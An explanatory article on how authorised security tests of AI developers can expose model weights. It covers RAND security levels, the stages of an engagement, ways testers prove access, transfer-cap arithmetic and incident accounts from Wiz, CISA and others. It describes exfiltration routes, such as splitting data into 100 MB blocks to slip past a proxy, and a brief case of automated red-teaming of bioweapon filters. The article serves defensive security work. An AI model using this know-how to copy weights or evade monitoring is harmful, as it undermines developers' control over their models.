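# How security tests of AI developers can themselves expose model weights

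## What a security test of an AI developer involves

A security test of an AI developer is an authorised attack on the company's computers, offices, staff and suppliers. The developer hires or invites people to try what a thief would try, so that it can learn where its defences are weak. For a company such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, the main target is a set of very large files that hold its most capable models. Testers who reach those files temporarily have the same access a thief would have, so the test itself can expose the files.

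### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without its developer.

Most discussion of weight security now uses a five-level scale from RAND (2024), an American research organisation with a long record in national security. RAND argues for concentrating on weights because a model costs far more to make than to misuse. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took the equivalent of thousands of years of computing time on a single specialised chip and reportedly cost $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the architecture, the layout into which the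 weights fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights. These prices are from 2024, but the gap between them remains.

A developer cannot take back stolen weights, though it can cut off access to a model running on its own machines. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in an April 2026 incident a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model on the developer's servers. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic was able to contain the access within 90 minutes of learning of it because the model was running on machines under its control and the contractors never had the weights. A thief with the weights runs the model on other machines, where the developer cannot cancel access or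 see how the model is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, adds that stolen weights may come without any of the developer's safeguards.

The large size of the weight files helps the defender. RAND describes the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, as running to terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or block than the theft of a design that an engineer can memorise.

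### Attacking the company and attacking the model

One of the two common meanings of "red-teaming" in AI is trying to make a model give harmful answers. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of goals, included a target of "world-class internal red-teaming", which the company declared met in October 2026. The work behind that goal was an automated system that looked for ways past the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, on eight questions and three generations of filter. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations, and it took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

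A tester who gets past a model's filter comes away with a prompt that is dangerous in the wrong hands, but the developer can fix the filter. An attack on the company instead targets the systems that store the model's weights. If it succeeds, the tester may obtain a copy of the weights, and no later fix can make that copy safe.

Attacks on the company come in two main forms, penetration tests and red-team exercises. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find weaknesses. It usually covers a named system, lasts days or weeks, and produces a list of flaws. The people who defend the system often know about the test. A red team, in the security sense used from here on, is a group authorised to imitate a particular kind of attacker, usually over weeks or months and without warning the defenders. It has the broader aim of finding out whether that attacker could reach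 the weights and whether anyone would notice.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes how an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own use of AI. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time of the report. Anthropic left specific weaknesses of the monitoring out of the public version of the report.

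### The course of an engagement

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a criminal group could copy the weights of its newest model.

A security test begins with someone who has legal authority over the systems signing a permission. Without it, the testers' actions would be crimes. A developer seldom owns every system the attack passes through. Its models may be stored in a cloud company's data centre, and the cloud company's terms then limit what the developer can permit. The developer also appoints a control group, the few people in the organisation who know about the test and can stop it.

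The next step is to agree on the rules of engagement, which set out in writing what testers may attack, how and when they may do it, and what they must do with what they find. The agreement lists the systems that are out of bounds, whether testers may send deceptive emails to staff or try to enter an office, and whom they must call if something breaks. It should also define the target precisely, since "reach the weights" could mean seeing the files in a directory or copying them out of the developer's systems.

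The testers next try to get into the developer's network. They may trick an employee into giving up a password, exploit a flaw in an internet-facing server, or get in through a supplier. In some engagements the developer skips this stage and gives them an ordinary employee's laptop and account, on the assumption that a patient attacker would eventually get that far. Either way, the testers usually install a small program on the first machine so they can send it commands from their own server.

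The testers then move through the network. The first machine holds passwords and access tokens for other machines, which may hold more. The testers work out which people and programs can read the weights, such as researchers, the engineers who run the servers, and automated jobs that load a model every time it starts. RAND observes that most work with a model does not require free access to the full weights, so a developer can require that work to go through restrictive interfaces. The testers look for accounts that have been exempted from those restrictions.

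To reach the target, a red team must get past the controls around the weights themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten of these controls, including caps on how fast data can leave the network, two-person approval for access to weights, a list of the only programs that may run, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. Readers outside the company therefore know very little about how well the controls work, which a red team could find out.

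Testers then need proof of access, which is anything they record or take to show that they reached a target. It can be as little as a screenshot of a list of files. A tester might also read a few bytes, leave a harmless marker beside the files, copy a dummy file of the same size, or, at the most extreme, copy the real weights. To imitate a whole theft, the team must also do some staging, which means gathering copies of data in one place before moving them out.

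The report describes each step of the attack, with times and evidence, so that the defenders can compare it with their own logs and see where they might have caught the intruders. The test records include this report along with logs, screenshots, captured data and attack paths. They show defenders what to fix, but a thief could also use them to break in.

During clean-up, the testers remove their programs, close the accounts they opened and restore the settings they changed, while the developer replaces any passwords the testers captured. Any tools, accounts, credentials or changed settings that they miss, and that still work after the test has ended, are called residual access. Some weeks or months later, the same team or another one carries out a retest, repeating the steps that succeeded to check the repairs. The retest gives both sides a reason to keep the records until then.

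### Who holds what at the end

A typical engagement leaves material with several parties, and the contract between developer and testers binds only some of them.

| Party | Part in the test | What it usually holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | Approves the test, follows it, can stop it | The full report, the permission, the list of changes to undo |
| Defenders | Respond as if to a real attack | Their own logs and alerts, later some or all of the report |
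| Red team | Carries out the attack | Notes, screenshots, captured passwords and data, its tools and servers, drafts of the report |
| Cloud companies and other suppliers | Own some of the machines or software under attack | Their own logs, and findings about their products |
| Government body or auditor, if one takes part | Orders the test, supplies intelligence or reviews the result | A copy or summary of the report |

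The red team's members also remember how they got in. A contract can forbid them to talk about it but can't stop them from doing so.

### RAND's two scales

How hard a red team should try depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. A RAND report that drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, industry and AI companies sorts attackers into five operational capacities, which it calls thresholds along a continuum. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professionals who take opportunities as they come. OC3 covers crime syndicates and insiders, OC4 the ordinary operations of leading state hacking services, and OC5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, rate a developer's protection of its weights by the attackers it can withstand. A company at SL3 can probably stop OC3 attackers but should not count on stopping OC4.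 A red team of a handful of people working for two months may stand in fairly well for a crime syndicate, but if they fail to reach the weights, the developer has learned little about whether it could stop a state that would assign far more people for years.

### Why tests are in demand

RAND's 2024 report recommended that developers bring in outside red teams able to imitate the relevant attackers. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere what the field should do first. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared library of security guidance, but were not among the ten items that participants rated most important. The result is therefore better evidence that good specifications would be worth their cost than that they would greatly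 improve security.

Three of the paper's twelve authors have a commercial interest because they work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers. Two of the three are founders with shares in it. The paper discloses this, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for any influence from Irregular. The paper's recommendation is also not independent of the one in the 2024 RAND report, because Dan Lahav, one of the founders, and Sella Nevo of RAND, a senior author of the new paper, co-wrote both documents.

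*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a separate argument for letting outsiders in. It finds that older industries normally have independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information, and that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack such auditors.

### The present state of weight security

As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes another kind of break-in, in 2023, when a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

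RAND's report counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. This is consistent with the record above, which concerns theft. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers before they appeared online in 2023, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, no one had to break in because people outside the company already had the weights with permission. Testers who copy weights as proof of access would also be outsiders holding them with permission.

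The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that tests have not exposed model weights. A red team that copies weights under contract has not stolen them, and neither the team nor the developer has much reason to announce that they were copied. If a test had exposed a frontier model's weights this way, the exposure could easily be missing from any public count.

The newest evidence on how well developers guard their weights is a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 about security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Other outlets word the rating slightly differently. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives it as at or just below level 3 (SL3), citing two people familiar with the matter, and notes that Reuters could not verify the story. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta,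 2026) says "at or below" in the text but "below" in the summary. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), published two days after the original, says level three or slightly under. "At or just below" is the safest reading, and it fits the view of Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies and told the *Financial Times* that they are "not even fully" at SL3.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer can currently protect against such attackers. Mehta lists Rosen's remedies, which include cutting systems off from outside networks and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures would slow development. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible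 within one or two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Faisal reports that Anthropic objected to the December reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. If that is right, the rating is an outside judgement, and Anthropic can dispute it until someone independent tests its security. A red team would provide firmer evidence, but it would need the access that the reviewers lacked.

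## Reasoning from the steps of a test: where exposure arises and how much proof is needed

A security test adds to the risk of theft partly because the red team needs access that a developer normally denies to outsiders. Testers may also work while some controls are relaxed, collect copies of the weights, leave tools behind and write down how they got in. The added risk depends largely on what the control group decides before the test begins, most of all on what it will accept as proof of access.

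### Five ways a test adds exposure

The most obvious exposure a test adds is live access. RAND's benchmark for SL3 allows at most 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them through an interface that limits how much data comes out. No outside service has access. Yet the same benchmark includes an outside red team that receives employee credentials, the system's design and code, and any further access that would help it test another part of the system. If 20 people could already copy the weights, giving a team of six the same permission would raise the total to 26. Both requirements can be met only if the testers can demonstrate a weakness without that permission.

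A dishonest tester could misuse live access, and so could an outsider who breaks into a tester's laptop or the server from which the team sends its commands. The exposure lasts for the weeks or months of the engagement. The control group can end part of it by closing the accounts it issued. Credentials that the testers captured are harder to cancel, because the developer has to replace every one and depends on the testers for a complete list. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a test in which the agency attacked an infrastructure operator for about three months at the operator's request. A search of one shared drive yielded 61 private login keys, including keys to two accounts with full control of hundreds of servers.

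Developers sometimes loosen controls so that a test can continue. They may exempt the testers' programs from blocking, open a network connection or tell the defenders to hold back. In the CISA test, the defenders had cut the red team back to four machines. The control group and the testers later agreed that the defenders should stop blocking the team and only report what they saw. A criminal who broke in during such a period might be mistaken for a tester. Any outsider attacking at the time could benefit from the looser controls, even without knowing about the test. The exposure lasts until someone restores the old setting, which may be long after the testers have left. Giving each exception an expiry time would close it automatically.

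A staged copy is the most dangerous of the five exposures while it exists, because nobody can undo its theft. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, weights sit in a few centrally managed places, and every new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND warns that a thief can take a less secure extra copy even if the rest of the system is well defended. Testers create such a copy when they gather the weights on an ordinary server. Anyone who can reach that server could then take the model, including employees who aren't authorized to see the weights. On the developer's own machines, the exposure ends when staff delete the copy and any backups of it. Once a copy has left the developer's network, the developer has to trust that none remains, because the testers can show that they wiped a disk but not that nobody copied it first.

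Access left over from a test can last for years, because nobody may be looking for it once the test ends. An outsider who scans the internet for weaknesses can find a forgotten tool or an open account without knowing that a test took place. CISA's testers altered scripts that ran when servers started, to keep their access, and restored the originals afterwards. Testers can also lose access to a machine before they have cleaned it, and CISA's team lost access to administrators' workstations partway through the test. Clean-up ends the exposure if someone checks the result against a full list of changes. Rebuilding the affected machines from a clean version is safer, because it works even if the list is incomplete.

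Test records describe an attack route that works, and often list which alarms did not go off. A thief could get them from the developer, the testers or anyone else who received the report. CISA's testers kept all the data from their assessment on command servers at several cloud companies, behind a private network connection and a second login factor. The records remain dangerous until the developer closes the route. Destroying them also helps, but testers need them for the retest. Short repair deadlines let testers retest and destroy the records sooner. Gekker and colleagues suggest, as examples, two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for high-priority ones, with a retest to confirm the repair. A weakness in a network's basic design may take far longer to fix, and a report that describes it stays useful to a thief until then.

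Before the test starts, the control group can set an end date for live access, exceptions and staged copies, but not for a tool it doesn't know about or a report that someone else has copied. A leftover tool and a copied report are also more dangerous together, because if the report lists the tool, a thief can use the report to find the tool and the tool to get in.

### When a test pays for itself

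A developer accepts these exposures to find and fix weaknesses. Whether a test is worthwhile depends on the risk of theft without it, the share of that risk that the repairs remove, and the risk that the test adds. No theft of weights has been publicly confirmed, so nobody can estimate these quantities from past cases. All the numbers that follow are therefore illustrative.

Suppose the developer faces a 4% risk of theft each year, and fixing the flaws the testers find would cut it to 3%. The test lowers the overall risk within a year only if the test itself adds less than one percentage point. If it adds 0.4 points, the risk for the year falls by 0.6 points, but if it adds 1.5 points, the risk rises by half a point.

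| What happens to the findings (illustrative) | Period counted | Theft risk without the test | Theft risk with the repairs | Most the test may add, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at once | 1 year | 4.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| Fixed after four weeks | 1 year | 4.0% | 3.1% | 0.9 |
| Fixed after six months | 1 year | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.5 |
| Fixed at once, full benefit lasts | 3 years | 11.5% | 8.7% | 2.8 |
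| Fixed at once, benefit halves each year | 3 years | 11.5% | 9.9% | 1.6 |
| Never fixed | Any | No change | No change | 0 |

The three-year figures are the chance of at least one theft in three years, so they are slightly less than three times the yearly figures. If a test's benefit lasts three years, a developer can reasonably accept nearly three times as much risk from the test. But developers keep changing their systems, and new servers, staff and suppliers bring new weaknesses, so the row in which the benefit fades is more realistic.

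If the developer never fixes the flaws a test finds, the test leaves the developer worse off, however small the added risk, and that risk keeps growing for as long as a record of the open route survives. Managers sometimes knowingly leave a flaw open. At the operator that CISA tested, the security team had warned management about outdated software on a web server, and management accepted the risk. A participant in the operator's programme for reporting flaws then exploited the flaw. Because of this, the security team gained support for a protective filter, but it set the filter to monitor traffic without blocking it, and CISA's testers found the flaw still open.

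The same arithmetic applies to the risk from an extra copy of the weights. If the testers keep a copy for three months, until the retest, on a system as secure as the developer's, a yearly risk of 4% adds about one percentage point over that quarter, which cancels the first year's benefit. The added risk would be higher at a testing firm with weaker security.

Smaller mistakes can outweigh the benefit of a test when a developer is already well defended. If the yearly risk is only 1%, the same proportional improvement lowers it by a quarter of a percentage point. The benefit of the repairs also depends on the attacker. Repairs that stop a crime syndicate may do little against a state, while a leaked report or a stray copy would help both.

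### A worked example: proving access to a one-terabyte model

A model with a trillion parameters, or individual weights, fills one terabyte (a million megabytes) if each parameter is stored in one byte. A connection of one gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes each second, so a thief would need 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to copy the file out. If the developer caps outgoing data at one gigabyte a day, the same copy takes 1,000 days.

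A thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that a version with only half a byte per weight would still perform well, and notes that a quarter of some models' weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. Under both assumptions, a thief would need to copy only 125 GB, which would take about 17 minutes on the open connection and 125 days under the cap.

RAND's suggested limits are much tighter than one gigabyte a day. One of its examples for SL3 is a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, releasing a terabyte would take about 285 years. For SL4, it suggests that all connections together release no more than about 5% of the weights' size in a year, whereas a gigabyte a day would release 36.5% of a terabyte of weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such caps extremely useful and easy to work within, while others thought them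 ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The control group has to decide how far testers should go to show they could have taken this file. The five options compared here are an illustration, not an established standard.

| Proof of access | What it establishes | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Documented path | The steps up to the weights worked, and the settings appear to permit the last one | A written route |
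| File listing | Testers could see the files | The route, and the models' names, sizes and locations |
| Hashes of blocks chosen by the control group | Testers could read the real contents | The route, and read access while the check runs |
| Dummy file of equal size | That much data could leave by this route, with or without anyone noticing | The outgoing route while it stays open |
| Real copy | Testers could both read and remove the real file | The whole model, wherever the copy has been |

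When testers document a path to the weights, they stop before touching the files and rely on their record of the steps that led there. The record doesn't prove that the last step would work, because nobody has tried it. For example, an account with permission to read the weights might still need a second person's approval. Gekker and colleagues want specifications to define how developers should treat weaknesses that a red team identifies but cannot exploit. Without such a rule, a sceptical manager can easily dismiss the finding.

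A file listing goes one step further, and testers already use similar evidence. CISA's team sent the control group screenshots to show that it had full control of sensitive systems. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Post Exploitation* guide limits testers to showing details such as file permissions, record counts and file names when they would otherwise store legally regulated data on their own systems. However, a listing may not prove that testers could read the weights, because many systems let an account see a file's name without letting it open the file.

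Testers can use hashes to show that they can read the contents. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can in practice reconstruct a large block of data from its hash. Once the testers report that they have reached the file, the control group picks 50 random positions in it. The testers then run a small program on the server that holds the weights. At each position, the program reads one megabyte, calculates its hash and discards the data. The testers send back the 50 hashes, which total 1,600 bytes if each is 32 bytes long, and the control group compares them with hashes from its own copy of the file.

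The control group should choose the positions only after the testers claim access, so that the testers can't prepare the answers in advance. Random positions also stop them from copying the answers from a list of hashes that engineers keep for checking files. Fifty blocks of one megabyte make up 0.005% of the file. RAND doubts that even 1% of a model's weights would be of much use to a thief, and in this check the blocks don't leave the server. Correct hashes for all 50 blocks are still good evidence of access to the rest of the file, because testers who could read only 90% of it would get them all right about one time in 200.

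If the server stores the weights encrypted, hashes of the stored file show only that testers could take something unreadable, so the control group should ask for hashes of the decrypted weights. An account that can read 50 blocks can usually read the others too, so the developer should watch the session and close it as soon as the hashes match.

Hashes do not show whether the data could leave the network. To find out, testers can send a dummy file of equal size by the route a thief would use. The file should contain random bytes, because zeros would compress to almost nothing and give the defenders too little to notice. It also needs the same labels and permissions as the real weights, so that monitoring tools treat it the same way. At full speed the transfer takes 2.2 hours, long enough to see whether anyone reacts. If transfers are capped at one gigabyte a day, testers can check the cap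 in a day, without waiting the 1,000 days a full transfer would take. Sending two gigabytes that day would prove that the cap had failed, while a cut-off at one gigabyte would be good evidence that it works on that route.

Copying out the real weights shows in one step that the testers can both read and remove them. It also sends the weights through every machine on the way out, which may include a staging server, relays that the testers rent from cloud companies, and the testers' own storage. The testers could protect the copy outside the network by encrypting it before it leaves, so that only the control group can decrypt it. But the outgoing data would then look the same as an encrypted dummy file, which removes most of the reason for using the real weights.

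### Invented records at the Interior Department

Government testers have used substitute data in a real test of this kind. *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024), a report by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, describes a week-long test attack on a cloud system that held sensitive personal data on tens of thousands of federal employees. The office wanted to know whether the department's data-loss prevention software would stop a thief by inspecting outgoing traffic, blocking sensitive data and alerting the defenders.

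The testers used a public website to generate fictitious personal records that followed the same rules as real ones, so that the department's security software would treat them as genuine. They started inside the system, on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), with an ordinary, unprivileged account. They installed no tools that would make theft easier. They used well-known methods to send sets of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 records to their own cloud account, and watched the department's security logs and incident tracker as they did so. Under the rules of engagement, the department could have ended the test at any time by cutting off the testers' machine.

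Over the week, the testers made more than 100 attempts to take out data and removed over a gigabyte, containing more than 30 million invented records. The software blocked none of the attempts, and none set off the department's incident response. For their final attempt, the testers tried to get caught by dropping the tricks that thieves use to avoid detection, but the department missed that one too. A different defence worked when the testers imitated an infected machine trying to contact known malicious servers. They made dozens of these attempts, and the department or CISA blocked every one.

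The invented records let the testers demonstrate a large theft without taking anyone's personal data. But according to a footnote in the report, the department gave the testers a copy of the system, containing the same data as the original, so that the test would not disrupt its work. According to an appendix, the testers instead worked in the production environment, the one in everyday use. If the footnote is right, the test created a second store of real personal data, even though the testers took none of it. An AI developer that builds a copy of its systems for testers should reproduce the controls and leave out the weights.

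The method applies to weights better than the result does. Software can search for personal records because they have recognisable formats, such as the pattern of a social security number. Weights look much like random numbers, so a tool has to recognise them by their label, their volume or a stored fingerprint. One gigabyte is also only a thousandth of the model in the worked example, and defenders who overlook a gigabyte might notice a terabyte. A gigabyte spread over a week would easily stay under a cap of one gigabyte a day, so a similar test of an AI developer would need a larger dummy file.

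The Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General finished its evaluation in June 2023, and the department set December 2024 as its target for improving the data-loss software. A developer that took a year and a half to make its repairs would gain nothing from them in the first year, so any risk the test added would be a net loss for that year. The inspectors would count the repair as complete only after their own retest succeeded. Their earlier experience supports this requirement. They had closed their recommendations from a cloud review published in 2015 based on information they received at the time, but during the new evaluation they found that the department's changes had not fully fixed some of the problems.

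CISA also used invented data in its test of the infrastructure operator. Its team tried to send out one gigabyte of mock sensitive information, but a proxy (a server that relays outgoing traffic) probably blocked it. The team then succeeded by sending the data in 100-megabyte blocks. Hours later, the operator blocked the domain the testers were using and removed their access to the machine. The mock data therefore revealed a working size limit, a simple way around it and a slow response. A thief could copy a terabyte of weights in 2.2 hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so defenders who took hours to react might well be too late.

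### Testing access and removal separately

Gekker and colleagues list restricted permissions among the reasons red-teaming can give a false sense of security. The objection applies to any test that stops at a file listing, because such a test doesn't try the later defences, including a second person's approval, the cap on outgoing data, the alarms and the defenders' response. The developer might conclude that its outer defences are weak and its inner ones sound, even though nobody has tested the inner ones.

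The testers can answer this by testing access and removal separately, starting a second exercise where the first one stopped. RAND's benchmarks take a similar approach. From SL3 upwards, reviewers test each independent layer of defence on its own, and if one layer fails, the whole system counts as having failed. At SL4, a team starts from the server that stores the weights and tries to get information out. The developer also places software inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself and to contact a machine on the internet. Both exercises can be run without breaking in first and without using real weights.

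Two simultaneous CISA tests, published in August 2026, show the value of starting a test from inside the network. At one of the two infrastructure organisations, defenders spotted the red team's first entry and isolated it. GRC Report describes how CISA then switched to an assumed-breach model, in which the testers begin with access to the network, and the defenders caught some of the later activity as well. Yet *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the testers ended with full control of both organisations' domains, the systems that manage their user accounts and computers. If CISA had stopped when the defenders caught the first entry, that organisation would have received a good result without learning that it had a serious weakness.

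Separate tests can still miss how defences work together. Suppose defenders have an even chance of noticing the break-in and an even chance of noticing the removal of the weights. If the two chances are independent, a thief gets through both stages unseen one time in four. If the same overstretched team is responsible for both stages and tends to miss both in the same weeks, the figure could be close to one in two. Testing the stages separately would give the developer the same results in either case. Defenders might also ignore a faint alarm in each separate test but act if both alarms sounded on the same day.

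A developer can avoid most of this problem by running the two parts as one continuous exercise. The testers break in, reach the real weights and prove it with hashes. They then send out the dummy file from the same account and machine. The defenders see one intrusion from start to finish, and the testers carry out every step except removing the real weights.

The remaining controls react to the contents of the file, such as software that compares outgoing data with stored fingerprints of the weights. Even if this software worked perfectly, it would let random bytes pass, so the control group can either add the dummy file's fingerprints to the stored set or use the weights of a model that anyone can already download. RAND points out that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. Testers can therefore take such a file out by any route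 without exposing anything new, and can pad it with random data if it is smaller than the model it stands in for.

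## Incident reports: testers who reached private AI models or real user data

The public cases in which a test came closest to exposing weights involve companies that host other people's models. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz described how its researchers had broken into three such companies: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP. The researchers were looking for flaws to report, and all three companies worked with them on the fixes. But the private models the researchers could reach belonged to the hosts' customers, who, as far as the published accounts show, had no part in the tests.

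### Private models at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish, store and run AI models. Many models are public, but customers also keep private ones there. Holmes reports in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism* that 50,000 organisations use the site, including Meta, Microsoft and Google.

Customers can run models on Hugging Face's servers. One common file format for models can contain program code as well as numbers, and loading the file runs the code. Wiz hid commands in a copy of GPT-2, an old public model, and uploaded it. Hugging Face scans files in this format and flags those it considers dangerous, but it still ran the flagged files.

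Once inside, the researchers obtained credentials that let them act as one of Hugging Face's own machines. They listed the other programs running on the same group of servers and read some stored passwords and keys. In a separate service where customers host applications, they found an internal store of customers' packaged software. They could read and overwrite everything in it, so a malicious intruder could have replaced a customer's application with a tampered version.

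Wiz has described its access to customers' models in several ways. In its technical post, it wrote that its researchers "could gain" access. According to an entry in its catalogue of incidents, they did gain access, to both models and datasets. Ben-Sasson and Tzadik (2024), in *Isolation or Hallucination*, a talk about the whole project, listed "private models, weights, datasets, and even user prompts". The researcher Hillai Ben-Sasson made the strongest claim in an interview for TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024): "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts".

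All of these statements can be true if "access" means permission to open a file. A few researchers are unlikely to have opened millions of files, so Ben-Sasson's figure probably counts the files they could have opened. None of the statements mentions copying a private model out of Hugging Face, but Wiz doesn't say in its post on the case which files the researchers left unopened.

Hugging Face confirmed in its own post that the researchers had run code on its systems, and said it had resolved all the issues. It did not say what customer data they could have reached or whether it had checked its logs to find out. Customers could not have learned from either company's post whether a stranger had opened their private models. Neither post mentions replacing the secrets that Wiz obtained, though Hugging Face may have done so as part of the repairs.

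By the time the posts appeared, Hugging Face was using Wiz's products to look for weaknesses in its systems. Both companies therefore had a commercial reason to present the episode as a successful partnership, and neither was a neutral source on how far the researchers had gone. Wiz reported that Hugging Face was having its annual penetration test, which would check the repairs.

Hugging Face also put stronger barriers around the areas where models run. It kept accepting the risky file format because many people still use it, but it also offered a safer one and labelled suspect files. In June 2024, about two months after Wiz published its findings, Hugging Face detected suspicious activity in the application-hosting service and had to reset keys. TechTarget reports no link between the two events.

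### Replicate and SAP

At Replicate, another company that runs customers' models, Wiz also uploaded a model containing its own commands and used it to reach a shared queue of customers' requests. Each entry held a customer's prompt, some details about the customer and the model, and an address to notify when the answer was ready.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* says the researchers planned to alter a request they had sent from a second account, to prove that they could interfere with other people's requests. They took an entry out of the queue, changed its notification address to a server they controlled and put it back. The server then received both the prompt and the model's output, and could change the output.

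The second account served much the same purpose as a dummy file of weights, but the method still carried some risk. The queue was in live use, so a mistake could have disrupted customers' requests. The researchers may also have had to see parts of other customers' requests to learn that customers shared the queue. Wiz wrote that no customer data was compromised but did not explain how it or Replicate had established this.

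The access was also less serious than a copy of the weights. An attacker could have queried customers' private models, but only until Replicate fixed the flaw, which it did promptly after Wiz reported it in January 2024. The Hacker News (2024) reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw to attack customers.

SAP, a German maker of business software, offers a service on which companies train and run their own models. Researchers at Wiz, starting with an ordinary customer's access, gained administrator rights over the service's whole group of servers. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes shared storage that the researchers could open without a password, which held code and training data sorted by customer number. They could also read the keys customers had given SAP for their accounts with other cloud companies; the post's example shows the keys to Wiz's own account. The researchers tested one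 of SAP's own keys and confirmed that it let them read and change the company's stored software.

In the same post, Wiz wrote that it had gained access to customers' private files and that no customer data was compromised. Both statements can be true only if "compromised" means something like stolen or misused. A developer whose weights were involved would also need to know whether anyone opened the file, how much of it left the server, and where the data went.

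Wiz reported its findings to SAP on 25 January 2024. On 16 February, SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the exposed keys, but 12 days later Wiz reported that it had bypassed the fix using two new flaws. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May, 111 days after the first report. Wiz's records of the break-in remained sensitive throughout that time. Without the retest, SAP might have believed in February that the problem was solved.

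### A second visit to the same queue

Replicate's repair closed one route to the shared queue, but Wiz's researchers later found another. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe using a flaw in NVIDIA software to break out of their assigned part of a Replicate machine. The software gives customers' programs access to the chips that run AI models. On the machine they found a password for the shared queue, which again exposed prompts and outputs. Anyone who had read Wiz's 2024 post already knew that the queue existed and what passed through it. A test report can therefore help attackers even after the developer has closed the route it describes, because it also reveals what is worth looking for.

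At DigitalOcean, a cloud company, the same flaw gave the researchers credentials for a group of more than 700 machines. They could have accessed models, source code and customers' secrets. To demonstrate this, they retrieved a secret that, judging from their slides, appears to have belonged to their own test program.

Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld (2026) compare attacks of this kind on Replicate, DigitalOcean and Microsoft Azure. The attack had little effect at one provider, alerted the defenders at another and took over the entire service at the third. The researchers attribute the difference to how well each provider separated its customers from one another and from its own systems. Defenders who notice an intrusion can also check the testers' account against their own logs, which is much better than asking the testers what they opened.

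Nearly all the evidence about these incidents comes from Wiz, which sells protection against such break-ins and chooses which cases to publish. If its researchers failed to get into a host's systems, or a host objected to publication, the public might never hear of it. The published cases therefore can't show how often testers reach private models, though they do show that a small team can do it starting from ordinary customer accounts.

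The first step would probably be harder at a developer that mainly runs its own models, since hosts such as Hugging Face run strangers' code as part of their business. But a developer that keeps its weights on rented machines also depends on the cloud company to keep its customers separate. Researchers testing the cloud company could get within reach of the weights without the developer's control group knowing about the test or being able to stop it.

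### Facebook, Wes Wineberg and the Instagram keys

In 2015, Facebook, which owned Instagram, and a security researcher, Wes Wineberg, disagreed about how much a tester needs to take to prove that a security flaw exists. Wineberg was a contract worker for Synack, a security-testing company, but he was working in his own time under Facebook's bug bounty. A friend had told him about an Instagram server that anyone could reach from the internet.

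On 21 October Wineberg reported a flaw that let him run commands on the server. A day later he reported that he had reached about 60 employee accounts in its database, and he cracked 12 of the passwords. Facebook put the server behind a firewall. According to Threatpost, Wineberg said Facebook told him on 28 October, without explanation, that the second report was outside the programme's scope. In November Facebook paid him $2,500 for the first report.

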